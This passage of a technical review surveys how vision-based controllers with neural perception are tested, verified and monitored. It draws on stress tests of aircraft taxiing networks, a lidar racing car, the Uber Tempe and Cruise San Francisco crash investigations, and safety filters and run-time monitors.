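A colour camera with 1,000 by 600 pixels can produce far too many pictures to search directly. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, avoid most of them by asking first when a misreading could matter. Their main example is a car that brakes automatically for a stationary car ahead. Radar measures the distance up to 30 m, and beyond that the system relies on a network that decides whether a camera picture contains a car. The search has five steps:

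1. Assume that the network is always right, and find the starting speeds and distances from which the car avoids a crash. If it crashes anyway, perception is not to blame.
2. Assume that the network is always wrong, and find the starting points from which the car still avoids a crash. Misreadings there are harmless.
3. Keep the starting points that are safe in step 1 but not in step 2. This is the *region of uncertainty*, where perception decides the outcome.
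4. Look for pictures that the real network misreads, but only at distances in that region.
5. Run the whole system with those pictures to see whether it crashes.

The first two steps use only speed and distance, so they need no pictures. For step 4, the researchers generated pictures of a car on a desert road, varying the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. They spread 1,000 samples evenly over these three variables. AlexNet, an existing image classifier, tended to miss cars between the road's two lanes.

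They then tried dim pictures of a car in that position. At 25 mph and 40 m from the obstacle, the braking system failed with a score of −24.6, meaning the simulated car went 24.6 m past the obstacle. It also failed at 27 mph from 45 m and at 31 mph from 56 m. When the researchers moved the obstacle to one side of the road in the 27 mph case, the network recognised it and the car stopped with 9 m to spare.

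Other misreadings did no harm. At 25 mph from 45 m, the network failed to detect the obstacle in the picture, but the car still stopped in time. A second classifier, Inception-v3, misread an isolated picture of a car less than 5 m away, where the braking system uses radar instead of the network. A test of the network alone would not have distinguished these misreadings from the harmful ones.

A loop might be safe when perception is always right and when it is always wrong, yet fail when right and wrong readings alternate, so testing only these two extremes could miss some failures. This seems unlikely for a braking car, since never seeing the obstacle should be close to the worst case. The concern is more serious for steering, where an estimate can be wrong in either direction and by any amount, so there is no single "always wrong" version to test.

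### Changing the pixels

Julian and colleagues used *adaptive stress testing* to search for harmful sequences of errors on the taxiing aircraft. The method uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, but here the program controls the environment instead of the aircraft. It receives a small penalty for each disturbance, which increases with the disturbance's size, and a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. It therefore searches for the most likely sequence of disturbances that takes the aircraft off the taxiway, on the assumption that small disturbances are more likely than large ones.

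A direct search would be impractical because it would have to choose changes to 128 pixels at every step. The team therefore used Marabou, a tool for verifying neural networks. Given an image and a limit on how much each pixel may change, Marabou finds the changes that push the steering furthest left or right. The search then only has to choose the direction and the limit at each step.

The search managed to take the aircraft off the taxiway with changes of up to 2.8 per cent of the brightness range, but not with changes of up to 2.7 per cent. At 4 per cent, pushing the aircraft steadily to the left took it off in 11 steps. At 3.5 per cent, a steady push was too weak, but the search found that steering right and then sharply left worked. Random changes of the same size never took the aircraft more than 5 m from the centre, even though the program picked the most harmful of 5,000 random patterns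 at each step. Ordinary sensor noise of that size is therefore probably much less dangerous than the tailored patterns.

The swing from right to left is surprising because, in the simplified taxiing model, a well-timed error does hardly more harm than a constant one. Julian and colleagues used slightly different steering weights and X-Plane's own simulation of the aircraft, which may explain part of the difference, but the images suggest another reason. Under the same pixel limit, disturbances affected the steering much more when the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between two dashes. When the team replayed the learned disturbances from other points along the taxiway, the aircraft ran off it only if it crossed in a gap. The swing therefore seems to have worked partly by bringing the aircraft to a place where the network was easier to fool.

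This gives engineers a weakness to correct, although no real runway would produce pixel changes chosen to do the most harm at each step. The result at 2.7 per cent does not prove safety, because the search began from a single point near the centre and tried only the strongest push in each direction.

### Changing the weather and the time of day

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* describes a search for failures that could plausibly occur in ordinary use. Researchers at Berkeley and Boeing tested Boeing's TaxiNet with VerifAI, a set of tools that generates tests, runs them in a simulator and records the scores. In the X-Plane simulator, they varied the aircraft's position across and along the runway, its heading, the clouds, the rain and the time of day, but did not alter pixels directly. Boeing did not tell the Berkeley team which images it had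 used to train the network, so the team could not look for gaps in the training data.

Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline, a much stricter condition than staying on the runway. Because the tests started up to 8 m off the centreline and up to 30 degrees askew, the researchers gave the aircraft 10 seconds to get within that limit, then required it to stay there for the rest of a 30-second run. Randomly chosen conditions were enough to find failures without an optimiser. In over 4,000 such runs, TaxiNet met the requirement only 55.2 per cent of the time, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1 per cent of runs.

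Plotting the scores against each variable revealed three problems. TaxiNet did badly in the dim early morning. It also veered off about 1,450 m down the runway, where a second runway crosses the first and interrupts its markings. Finally, it did worse on clear afternoons than under dark clouds, although the picture was brighter. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the frame after noon when the sky was clear. When they repeated the tests with shadows switched off in the simulator, the irregular afternoon results disappeared.

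They also reran the failed simulations with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates. The aircraft met the requirement every time, so the network's errors rather than the controller had caused the failures.

The team retrained the network on new simulator images, using the same number as before, and repeated the tests.

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
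| --- | --- | --- |
| Boeing's original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Conditions spread evenly over the ranges | 83% | 0.6% |
| More images from the start of the runway and the crossing | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining removed the dependence on clouds and time of day. The extra images of the crossing improved performance there, but the aircraft still usually strayed several metres, and it did worse on the rest of the runway than after training on the other two new sets. Adding images of the crossing to the random set, instead of building a new set, lowered the success rate from 82 to 73 per cent. Knowing where a network fails is not enough to repair it. The researchers say that a 14 per cent failure rate is far too high for a safety-critical system, though TaxiNet is a prototype that Boeing does not intend to deploy.

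These percentages apply to the chosen test conditions, which include starts that a pilot would rarely allow. They are useful for comparing versions of the network, but they are not estimates of how often the system would fail at an airport.

### Working back from the runway's edge

Simulating a run from every starting state takes a long time because the simulator has to draw a new image at every step. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* instead draws one camera image for each point on a grid of about a million states and records the resulting steering command. Each state consists of the aircraft's position across the runway, its position along the runway and its heading. A program then works backwards from the runway's edge, using the recorded commands to find every state from which the aircraft would eventually leave the runway.

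This took about 6.5 hours, compared with an estimated 67.5 days to simulate a run from each state. The result is an approximation because the program has the commands only at the grid points. It can miss a failure that depends on a detail between those points, but anyone can check a failure it predicts by running the simulator from that state.

One group of failures started on the right side of the runway, 110 m along it. In the morning, the network mistook a painted strip at the side of the runway for the centreline and steered towards it. Random simulation took 145 runs on average to find this failure once. When the researchers covered the strip with a patch of runway colour, the aircraft taxied safely. It also taxied safely at night, when the strip was too dark to see. Elsewhere, darkness caused failures because the network could no longer detect the centreline.

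The failures were also more common to the right of the centreline than to the left. The camera is on the right wing, so an aircraft on the left has more of the runway in view.

The later study, *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, covered five runways, three times of day and two kinds of cloud. Computing a grid over all these conditions would be slow, so the team trained a network to predict which states lead to failure. Training took about 15 hours, but the network adds another source of error, and the team had to train a separate one for each runway. Cloud had little effect on the aircraft, probably because the perception software averages and shrinks each picture first. The aircraft's shadow had no significant effect in the evening either, although shadows had caused errors in Boeing's TaxiNet. Failures found in one network therefore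 do not reliably predict failures in another.

The 2022 study also tested a wheeled indoor robot with a much larger network, a modified ResNet-50. The robot tried to drive through gaps that were too narrow, and into a glass door through which the floor was visible. It also drove into a plain wall, but chose a better route when the researchers changed the wall's colour in the image. The analysis took 6.5 days for this robot's five state variables, so adding variables quickly lengthens the analysis here too.

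### How the searches compare with the proofs

All these taxiing studies use the same simulated aircraft type and X-Plane, but they test different loops.

| Analysis | Perception network | Controller | What can vary besides the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proof with an image generator | TinyTaxiNet, 128 grey pixels | Steering angle −0.74 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂ | Two latents |
| Adaptive stress testing | The same small design | Rudder command 0.015 p̂ + 0.008 θ̂ | Every pixel, up to a limit |
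| VerifAI | Boeing's TaxiNet | Boeing's steering controller | Clouds, rain, time of day |
| Working back from the edge | Network from Katz and colleagues' study, given colour frames | The same steering law as in the proof | Time of day; later also clouds and the runway |

The search found tailored pixel changes that drive the aircraft off the centreline. This does not contradict the proof that the aircraft settles near the centreline, because the image generator used in the proof does not produce such changes. The painted strip is more of a problem for the proof, because it is an ordinary part of the runway that a generator might fail to draw.

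The backward search supports the proof in one respect. It found that some aircraft starting close to the edge and pointing outwards leave the runway even with perfect estimates. Katz and colleagues had suspected this of the blocks they left undecided.

Searches are weakest at finding failures that depend on rare combinations of conditions. Trying ten settings for each of VerifAI's six variables would take a million runs, or nearly a year of simulated taxiing at 30 seconds per run. The samples could easily miss a failure that occurs only with a low sun, a wet patch and a particular heading.

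Searching in simulation cannot find failures caused by things the simulator does not draw. X-Plane seemed to show rain only when the rain setting was above about 25 per cent, so the VerifAI team could not test light drizzle. Julian and colleagues suggest adding large skid marks and reflective puddles, and checking the simulator against a real aircraft.

### Learned video models as simulators

Building realistic scenes by hand is slow, so some researchers now use a learned world model as the simulator. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a Google DeepMind team adapted the video generator Veo 2 to a two-armed robot. The model takes the current images from the robot's four cameras and a planned sequence of arm movements, and generates the images that should follow. The robot's real control network uses those images to compute the next movements, which closes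 the loop.

The team compared the predictions with more than 1,600 trials on real robots, using eight versions of the control network and five tasks. The model ranked the versions accurately, but its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones. To test unfamiliar conditions, the team used an image editor to add new objects or backgrounds to the first picture. For the best version, the model correctly predicted that a new object to handle would reduce performance the most, followed by a new background and then distracting toys.

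The team also generated scenes that combined a hazard, such as a sharp object, with an ambiguous instruction. The robot behaved unsafely in some of the resulting videos, and the researchers reproduced examples on a real robot. This is direct evidence that failures found in a world model can also occur in the real world. However, the tasks were short and done on a table top, with 8-second episodes in the main comparison. A vehicle at speed may be harder to predict.

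Akinwande and colleagues cite a different paper for this claim, *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*. In that paper, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) instead tested a monitor that checks a robot for signs of failure. They trained a world model only on normal runs, so that the model's uncertainty would rise when the robot did something unfamiliar. The data came from recordings of a real two-armed robot that a technician steered remotely to handle cables in a data centre.

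Ward and colleagues used 83 normal runs to develop the model and 7 more to set the alarm threshold. On 16 further runs, the resulting monitor correctly classified 95.1 per cent of the 9 failures and 87.9 per cent of the 7 normal runs, averaged over 32 ways of choosing the threshold data. Its overall accuracy was 92.0 per cent, compared with 89.3 per cent for the best alternative. The failure was usually a dropped cable. The monitor recognised failures that had already happened on the real robot, so the experiment does not show that a failure discovered inside a world model would also happen on the real robot.

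World models can also err in the opposite direction from Veo, by predicting success when the real robot would fail. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) studies this error and tries to correct it by training on recorded failures. The correction carried over only partly to failures such as a weak grip or letting go too early. One measure also overstated the improvement, because the retrained model had lowered its predictions for successful actions too. In a failure search, false predictions of success are more dangerous than false alarms, because engineers can rule out a false alarm by trying it on the real robot but have no reason to try a run that the simulator shows ending well.

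## Physical trials and accident investigations

Driving a real machine can expose failures whose causes are missing from the sensor model used in a proof or simulator. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, tested this by proving that a small racing car would stay clear of the walls and then driving it in the corridor that the proof described.

### A verified car that hit the wall

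The one-tenth-scale car drives around a square of corridors, always turning right. Its lidar scanner measures the distance to the nearest surface along up to 1,081 rays. A single neural network turns some of these distances into a steering angle ten times a second, without a separate position estimate. The angle can be up to 15 degrees left or right. The car runs at constant throttle, with a top speed of about 2.4 m/s.

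For the proof, the team replaced the lidar with geometry. The model works out which wall each ray hits and computes

distance = d / cos α

where d is the car's distance from that wall and α is the angle between the ray and the shortest line to the wall. Rays that run almost parallel to a wall are hard to bound. If the wall is 1 m away, turning the car by one degree changes the reading by about 0.3 cm at α = 10 degrees, but by 27 cm at α = 75 degrees. Near a corner, the same ray might also hit either of two walls, and the analysis must follow both cases.

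The car starts anywhere in a strip 20 cm wide in the middle of the corridor and drives for 7 seconds, long enough to take one corner. It must stay at least 0.3 m from the walls. The team trained 12 controllers that use 21 rays, six with each of the reinforcement learning algorithms DDPG and TD3. They then ran Verisig on 0.5 cm wide slices of the starting strip, and on thinner slices if the proof failed.

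Verisig verified seven of the 12 controllers, taking roughly 42 to 115 hours of processor time for each. The neural network took up about a tenth of the total time, and the car and the lidar model took up most of the rest. With 41 lidar rays, Verisig finished 98 of 100 slices for one controller and failed on another. It verified neither of the two controllers with 61 rays.

The team then ran each of the 12 controllers ten times with most of the corridor's reflective surfaces covered and ten times with them uncovered. A run counted as a crash if the car touched a wall.

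| Controllers | Crashes, surfaces covered | Crashes, surfaces uncovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five verified with 0.5 cm slices (all TD3) | 4 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Two verified only with 0.2 cm slices (both DDPG) | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Five not verified | 5 of 50 | 21 of 50 |
| All 12 | 11 of 120 | 44 of 120 |

One verified controller crashed in all ten runs with the shiny surfaces uncovered. The proof was correct for its model, but the model assumed that every ray returns the distance to a wall. When a shiny surface deflects a ray, the scanner receives nothing back and the reading looks like open space. A wall 1 m away then appears to be 5 m away, the longest distance the model allows. Some faulty readings persisted with the surfaces covered, and the researchers attribute the remaining crashes to those readings.

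When the surfaces were covered, controllers that Verisig had verified crashed in 9 per cent of runs, and those it could not verify crashed in 10 per cent. These figures support the claim that the lidar model was fairly accurate in those conditions, but not the stronger conclusion by Ivanov and colleagues that verification was strongly correlated with safe driving.

The difficulty of verifying a controller was a better warning sign. Needing thinner slices suggests that small changes in the input cause large changes in steering, and both verified controllers that needed them performed badly when rays were missing. But this test is unreliable, because two of the unverified controllers completed eight of their ten runs with the surfaces uncovered.

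The researchers reproduced the failures in simulation by deleting five rays at random near the corner. The controller that had crashed in all ten real runs was then safe in only 24 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 75 and 83 per cent for two of the TD3 controllers. However, they could not train a controller that coped with missing rays.

One response is to measure the sensor's errors instead of modelling their cause, as Geng and colleagues did for a similar racing car. Other guarantees have been tested only in small hardware trials. For example, the three successful office runs in the VISION-SLS study are consistent with a failure rate of up to 63 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence and assuming independent runs. Even ten successes in ten runs are consistent with a rate of up to 26 per cent.

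### Tempe: a pedestrian whose movement the software forgot

Accident investigations cover full-sized vehicles on public roads, often in great detail. But investigators choose cases because someone was harmed, so the cases cannot show how often such systems fail.

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), traces the error through the system in nearly tenth-of-a-second detail.

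The software combined lidar, radar and camera data to detect and track objects. It then classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", and predicted its path from its past positions and a typical goal for its class. The goal of a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for instance, was to continue along that lane. The NTSB explains what each stage did, but not which stages used neural networks.

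Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its past positions for the purpose of predicting its path. This is what happened to the pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
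| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Speed cannot be calculated from a single position, so the software treated her as stationary after every change of class except the last. At the last change, it immediately gave the "bicycle" a goal and predicted a path in the car's own lane. When the class stayed the same long enough to give her a history, the software assumed that she was travelling along the lane. It never predicted that she would walk across the road. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software could use observed speed to predict the path of a pedestrian who was not at a crosswalk, but only if it kept classifying the object as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

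The software's braking limits worsened the effect of the late prediction. It could slow the car by at most 7 m/s² and increase the braking by at most 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, a car at 45 mph needs about 42 m to stop, so it must start braking about 2.1 seconds before it would reach the obstacle. At that moment, the software still predicted that the "bicycle" would stay in the next lane.

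The software did not detect the emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, and it then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause needless violent manoeuvres. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over, but no alarm sounded when it began to alert the operator. After the delay, the software calculated that its permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision. By design, it then sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

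The car was about 22 m away when the software detected the emergency. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that without the delay, but with the same braking limits, it would still have hit her at more than 30 mph. By the same calculation, it would have stopped just short of her if it had immediately braked at 0.92 g, the rate police estimated it could reach on that road.

Two other safeguards failed. Volvo's emergency braking was off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The operator was looking down for about five of the last six seconds before the impact. The NTSB named the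 operator's distraction by a mobile phone as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing cause.

Testing the classifier alone would have revealed wrong labels, but not the danger in the next stage, which discarded the record of an object's movement when its label changed. The position tracker could have passed its own test, since the system tracked the pedestrian until the crash.

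Ordinary driving had not exposed the problem either. Uber's fleet had driven this test route about 50,000 times. In the previous 18 months, its cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and another vehicle had hit the test car in 33 of them. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks, to whom the software assigned no goal.

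Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its class changes and to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also removed the one-second delay and left Volvo's emergency braking on. When Uber simulated the crash with a later version, the software recognised the pedestrian 88 m away and braked more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact. This supports the diagnosis, though Uber ran the simulation itself and already knew about the crash.

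### San Francisco: a frontal collision recorded as a side impact

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then drove on for about 20 feet with her trapped underneath. A regulatory filing by Cruise (2024) contains an analysis of the crash by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

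The perception software had tracked the pedestrian correctly for more than half a minute. A deep-learning model predicted the paths of the people and vehicles around the car. Nearly two seconds before the Nissan hit the pedestrian, those predictions were consistent with a collision between them. But the planning software only checked whether either of their paths would cross the Cruise car's. It did not account for the possibility that the Nissan might hit the pedestrian and throw her into the next lane.

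After the first impact, the software tracked her only intermittently. It began to brake and steer 0.25 seconds before hitting her, because it had detected something in the space ahead. That slowed the car only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph.

A separate collision detection system then determined the car's response. It compared several streams of data with a threshold to determine whether a collision had happened, and used the object's tracked position to determine which side of the car the object had hit. Just before impact, the car's body hid most of the pedestrian from the lidar sensors, which detected only one raised leg pointing towards the next lane. The recorded position was therefore wrong, and the system classified the frontal collision as a side impact.

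The car would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was after a frontal collision, but after a side impact it had to pull over into the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the position as a stopping place. The car started moving again less than a tenth of a second after stopping.

The car reached 7.7 mph. A side camera showed the pedestrian's legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them. The car eventually stopped because one rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a vehicle fault. Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. Remote assistants connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over.

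Unstable classification contributed directly to the wrong path prediction in Tempe, but in San Francisco it had no effect on the response after the collision, because the collision system treated everything other than large objects and motor vehicles as a vulnerable person. The harm in San Francisco came from the wrong position. Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed. The software followed its design, which handled the situation badly.

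Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the Cruise car could have avoided its first impact with the pedestrian. Exponent concludes that it might not have been able to, even if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. Yet Exponent's own calculation shows that braking would have prevented the impact if commanded 0.78 seconds before contact. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before contact, so the software had about two seconds to react. Koopman therefore seems right that the collision was physically avoidable. He also points out that the car had more than doubled its speed while she was crossing its lane, because its model predicted that she would be out of the way in time.

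Outsiders can check only part of this account. Cruise hired Exponent and supplied the data, and most of the description of perception is redacted in the published version. It shows that path prediction used a neural network and that collision detection used thresholds, but not which parts of the tracking were learned. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) notes that even the number of cameras is redacted.

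Cruise had also been slow to explain the dragging. According to the law firm's report in the same filing, staff planned to show officials a video of the crash the next day without explaining it. Connection problems probably kept officials in three of the meetings from seeing the video clearly, and staff did not mention the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permit three weeks later. In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to a document from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the software could make a car try to pull over after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground, when it should stay still.

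### Regulators and cameras that cannot see

When the NTSB published its Tempe report in 2019, NHTSA had no mandatory performance standard for automated driving. NHTSA's policy listed 12 safety topics that developers could cover in a voluntary report, but gave no method for judging whether their safety processes were adequate. Much of NHTSA's scrutiny has therefore come after accidents.

One investigation concerns Tesla's driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving, which relies on cameras alone. A separate function is meant to detect when glare, fog or dust degrades the camera images and warn the driver to take over. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that the investigation began in October 2024, after a Tesla with the system engaged killed a pedestrian.

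NHTSA has since widened the inquiry to about 3.2 million vehicles and nine incidents. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that in the crashes the regulator reviewed, the system did not detect the poor visibility or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. In each crash, it also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The poor visibility therefore impaired the perception software and also kept the check meant to catch that failure from working in time.

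Tesla updated the detection function after the pedestrian's death, but further analysis showed that the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes. There may have been more crashes, because Tesla could not identify them consistently with its limited data and labelling. Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles therefore do not give a failure rate, especially without a record of how far those vehicles drove in fog or glare.

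The inquiry was still open in July 2026. *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 快科技, relays a report that NHTSA had sent Tesla 24 requests for information, with answers due by 12 August. In one, it asked for test records and messages related to an internal document whose title translates as "radar saves us". The inquiry also covers a 2024 change that turned the visibility warning from red to yellow and removed its sound. After this stage, NHTSA either closes the case or seeks a recall.

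## Checking and correcting perception while the system runs

Tesla's visibility warning runs alongside an unverified perception network and is meant to limit the harm when that network fails. Other systems add a part that can take over from the network, change the control input or change what the controller receives. If that part is simple enough to analyse, the loop may be safe even though the network is unverified.

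### Monitors for a taxiing aircraft

The aviation software standard DO-178C requires evidence that a program does what its requirements describe and nothing else. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, points out that nothing in a network's code traces back to a requirement, so engineers cannot produce this evidence in the usual way. A team at Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, therefore surrounded a neural network for aircraft taxiing with *run-time monitors*, programs that check a system while it operates. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020) describes this demonstration.

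The network steers the aircraft from camera images, while other programs independently estimate its distance from the centreline. The preferred estimate is calculated by adding up velocity measurements from satellite positioning over time. If the satellite signal is missing or less accurate, a conventional vision program finds the centreline by detecting edges. If neither works, an inertial unit adds up measured accelerations, starting from the last good estimate. A selector picks the estimate with the highest confidence. Another program predicts where the aircraft would come to a stop and orders it to continue, slow down or halt. Both this program and the selector were generated from formal specifications, with a proof that they are correct.

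Another monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the network's training data. This check helps the aircraft resume taxiing after a temporary stop. Ordering the aircraft to slow down also reduces unnecessary stops on the runway, because it gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates.

To test the monitors, the team deliberately trained two versions of the network badly, one on only morning images and the other on only afternoon images. The first had to taxi at 4 p.m. and the second at noon. The monitors intervened in both demonstrations and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer gives no failure rate, so the tests show that the design can work but not how reliably.

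Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, instead trained a monitor to recognise images that cause the whole loop to fail, using failures found in advance by working back from unsafe states. It did better than monitors that detect large perception errors or disagreement among several networks. The later study, *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, tested two fallbacks for the taxiing aircraft. One replaced the network's estimate with a noisy satellite estimate, and the other slowed the aircraft a little at every alarm until the monitor stopped flagging the camera's images. Adding the monitor and a fallback slowed the loop from 33 to 25 cycles a second.

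### What monitors can detect

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) surveys many other ways to detect a perception failure. Some monitors check the image. For example, a monitor can use a network trained to compress and rebuild normal images, and raise an alarm when the network rebuilds a new image badly. Others examine activity inside the perception network, as the guard on Boeing's TaxiNet did. A third group checks the output for inconsistencies, such as an object that keeps appearing and disappearing in successive frames. A similar check on object classes would probably have raised an alarm in Tempe, where the software repeatedly reclassified the pedestrian.

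The survey does not identify a best method, because studies evaluate the methods differently and their results conflict. In one comparison, several methods performed poorly despite good results in the papers that introduced them. Many monitors only try to detect images unlike the training data. Ferreira and colleagues argue that a monitor should instead be judged by how well it detects wrong estimates, since the network may estimate correctly from an unusual image and incorrectly from an ordinary one.

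Most of these studies also don't address what the system should do after an alarm. It could switch to a controller that doesn't use the faulty network, but a car in traffic may have no other way to find the road and the pedestrians. The usual alternatives are to brake hard, which can be dangerous on a motorway, or to hand control to a person, which is dangerous when there is little time to react.

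### Filtering the control input

A *safety filter* changes the control input rather than the estimate, and only when necessary. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) presents one that allows for a bounded perception error.

The filter needs a safety margin m(x), a number that is positive or zero in every safe state and negative in every unsafe one. Suppose that the control input u changes this margin at the rate A(x) + B(x)u. Here A(x) is the rate at which the margin changes with no input, and B(x) is the effect of each unit of input. With perfect perception, the system stays safe if the input always satisfies

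A(x) + B(x)u ≥ −α(m(x))

The function α limits how fast the margin may shrink. It increases with the margin and is zero when the margin is zero, so the system may approach the boundary of the safe set but not cross it. A margin that meets these requirements is a *control barrier function*.

The real controller knows only the estimate x̂, which may be wrong by up to ε. The measurement-robust version of the condition is

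A(x̂) + B(x̂)u − ε(LA + Lα + LB|u|) ≥ −α(m(x̂))

The new term accounts for the worst effect of an error of size ε. LA is the Lipschitz constant of A, so the margin's natural rate of change may be up to ε × LA lower than it appears. Lα is the corresponding constant for the permitted rate of shrinkage, α(m(x)), and LB is the one for the effect of the input. LB is multiplied by |u| because a mistake about that effect matters more when the input is large. An input that satisfies the new condition at the estimate also satisfies the original one at every state within ε of it. The filter chooses the input closest to the controller's preferred one that satisfies the new condition.

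For example, suppose a robot approaches a wall and its control input is its speed towards the wall. The margin is the distance to the wall, and α allows the robot to approach at half that distance per second. Since A is zero and B is always −1, LA and LB are both zero, and the condition becomes

speed ≤ 0.5 × (estimated distance − ε)

A robot that estimates a wall is 10 m away may drive at 5 m/s if its perception is perfect, but only at 4 m/s if the estimate could be wrong by 2 m. If the estimate falls to 1 m, a robot with this possible error has to back away, even though the wall could be 3 m away.

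In more complicated systems, a large enough ε can leave no input that passes. Dean and colleagues show that one exists if ε is below either of two limits:

|B(x̂)| / LB or (A(x̂) + α(m(x̂))) / (LA + Lα)

When ε is below the first limit, the input's effect outweighs the uncertainty about that effect, so a strong enough input will work. The theory allows inputs of any strength, but real brakes and motors have a maximum output. When ε is below the second limit, the system is safe enough with no input. An engineer can use these limits as an accuracy requirement for the perception network, but must halve both if the requirement is written in terms of the true state, because the estimate may be ε away from that state.

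The team tested the filter on a simulated Segway that had to keep its tilt within limits. When the tilt estimate was wrong by a constant 0.2, the robust filter kept the Segway safe but a standard filter did not. The same happened when a model trained on 800 camera images estimated the tilt and position. In that test, the estimates under the robust filter were wrong by up to 0.201, slightly more than the 0.2 the filter assumed, so the theorem did not strictly apply to the run. The team also estimated the Lipschitz constants from sampled points instead of proving them.

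Engineers often let the filter break the condition at a high penalty, so that it always returns an answer. This weakens the guarantee. The method also assumes that each state produces exactly one image and that no two states produce the same image. Above all, it needs a proven error bound ε, but machine-learning research usually reports average errors.

### Acting on the riskiest possible state

The filter allows for an error of fixed size around each estimate. Miao and colleagues use a third network to learn which true states could have produced the estimate, and this set can be wider in fog than in clear weather. The set is the *preimage* of a perception contract. A moving car cannot apply the contract directly because it does not know its true state.

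They tested the idea on a cruise controller in CARLA. The car has to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car ahead. YOLO, an object-detection network, finds the car ahead, and LaneNet finds the lane markings. Together with a depth camera, the two networks estimate the distance to that car, the distance from the lane centre and the heading error.

The third network is a *Bayesian neural network*, whose weights are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers. The software runs it many times on the same estimate, drawing new weights each time, and collects the resulting states. The team trained it on 5,000 pairs of estimates and true states, recorded during three hours of simulated driving in 20 kinds of weather.

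The software then scores the risk of each candidate state by how close the car would be to a collision, to the edge of the lane or to facing across the road. It discards candidates in which the car may already be unable to stay safe and gives the riskiest of the others to the ordinary controller. For example, if the car ahead could be anywhere from 12 to 25 m away, the controller acts as if it were 12 m away.

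Miao and colleagues prove that this keeps the car safe under three assumptions. The controller must be safe with perfect perception, the true state must always be among the candidates, and any input that is safe in a riskier state must also be safe in a less risky one. The last assumption is reasonable for braking, since braking hard enough to avoid a nearby car is also enough to avoid a distant one. It is doubtful for steering, because the input that steers a car away from the left edge of the lane could take a car near the right edge out of the lane. If the candidates include both positions, an input chosen for the riskiest one may be unsafe for the other.

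The 54 test scenarios combined a left curve, a right curve and a straight road with six weather settings and three steering controllers. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With YOLO and LaneNet, it was safe in the nine with clear skies but left its lane or crashed in all 45 with rain and fog. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of those 45 and did no harm in the nine with clear skies. In those 33, the car took on average 2.8 per cent longer to finish than with perfect perception.

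In the 12 scenarios that still failed, the true state had at some point been outside the candidate set, according to the logs. The car's control inputs were then based on the worst of several states, none of which was the true one. This violates the second assumption, so the failures do not contradict the theorem. On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2 per cent of the time.

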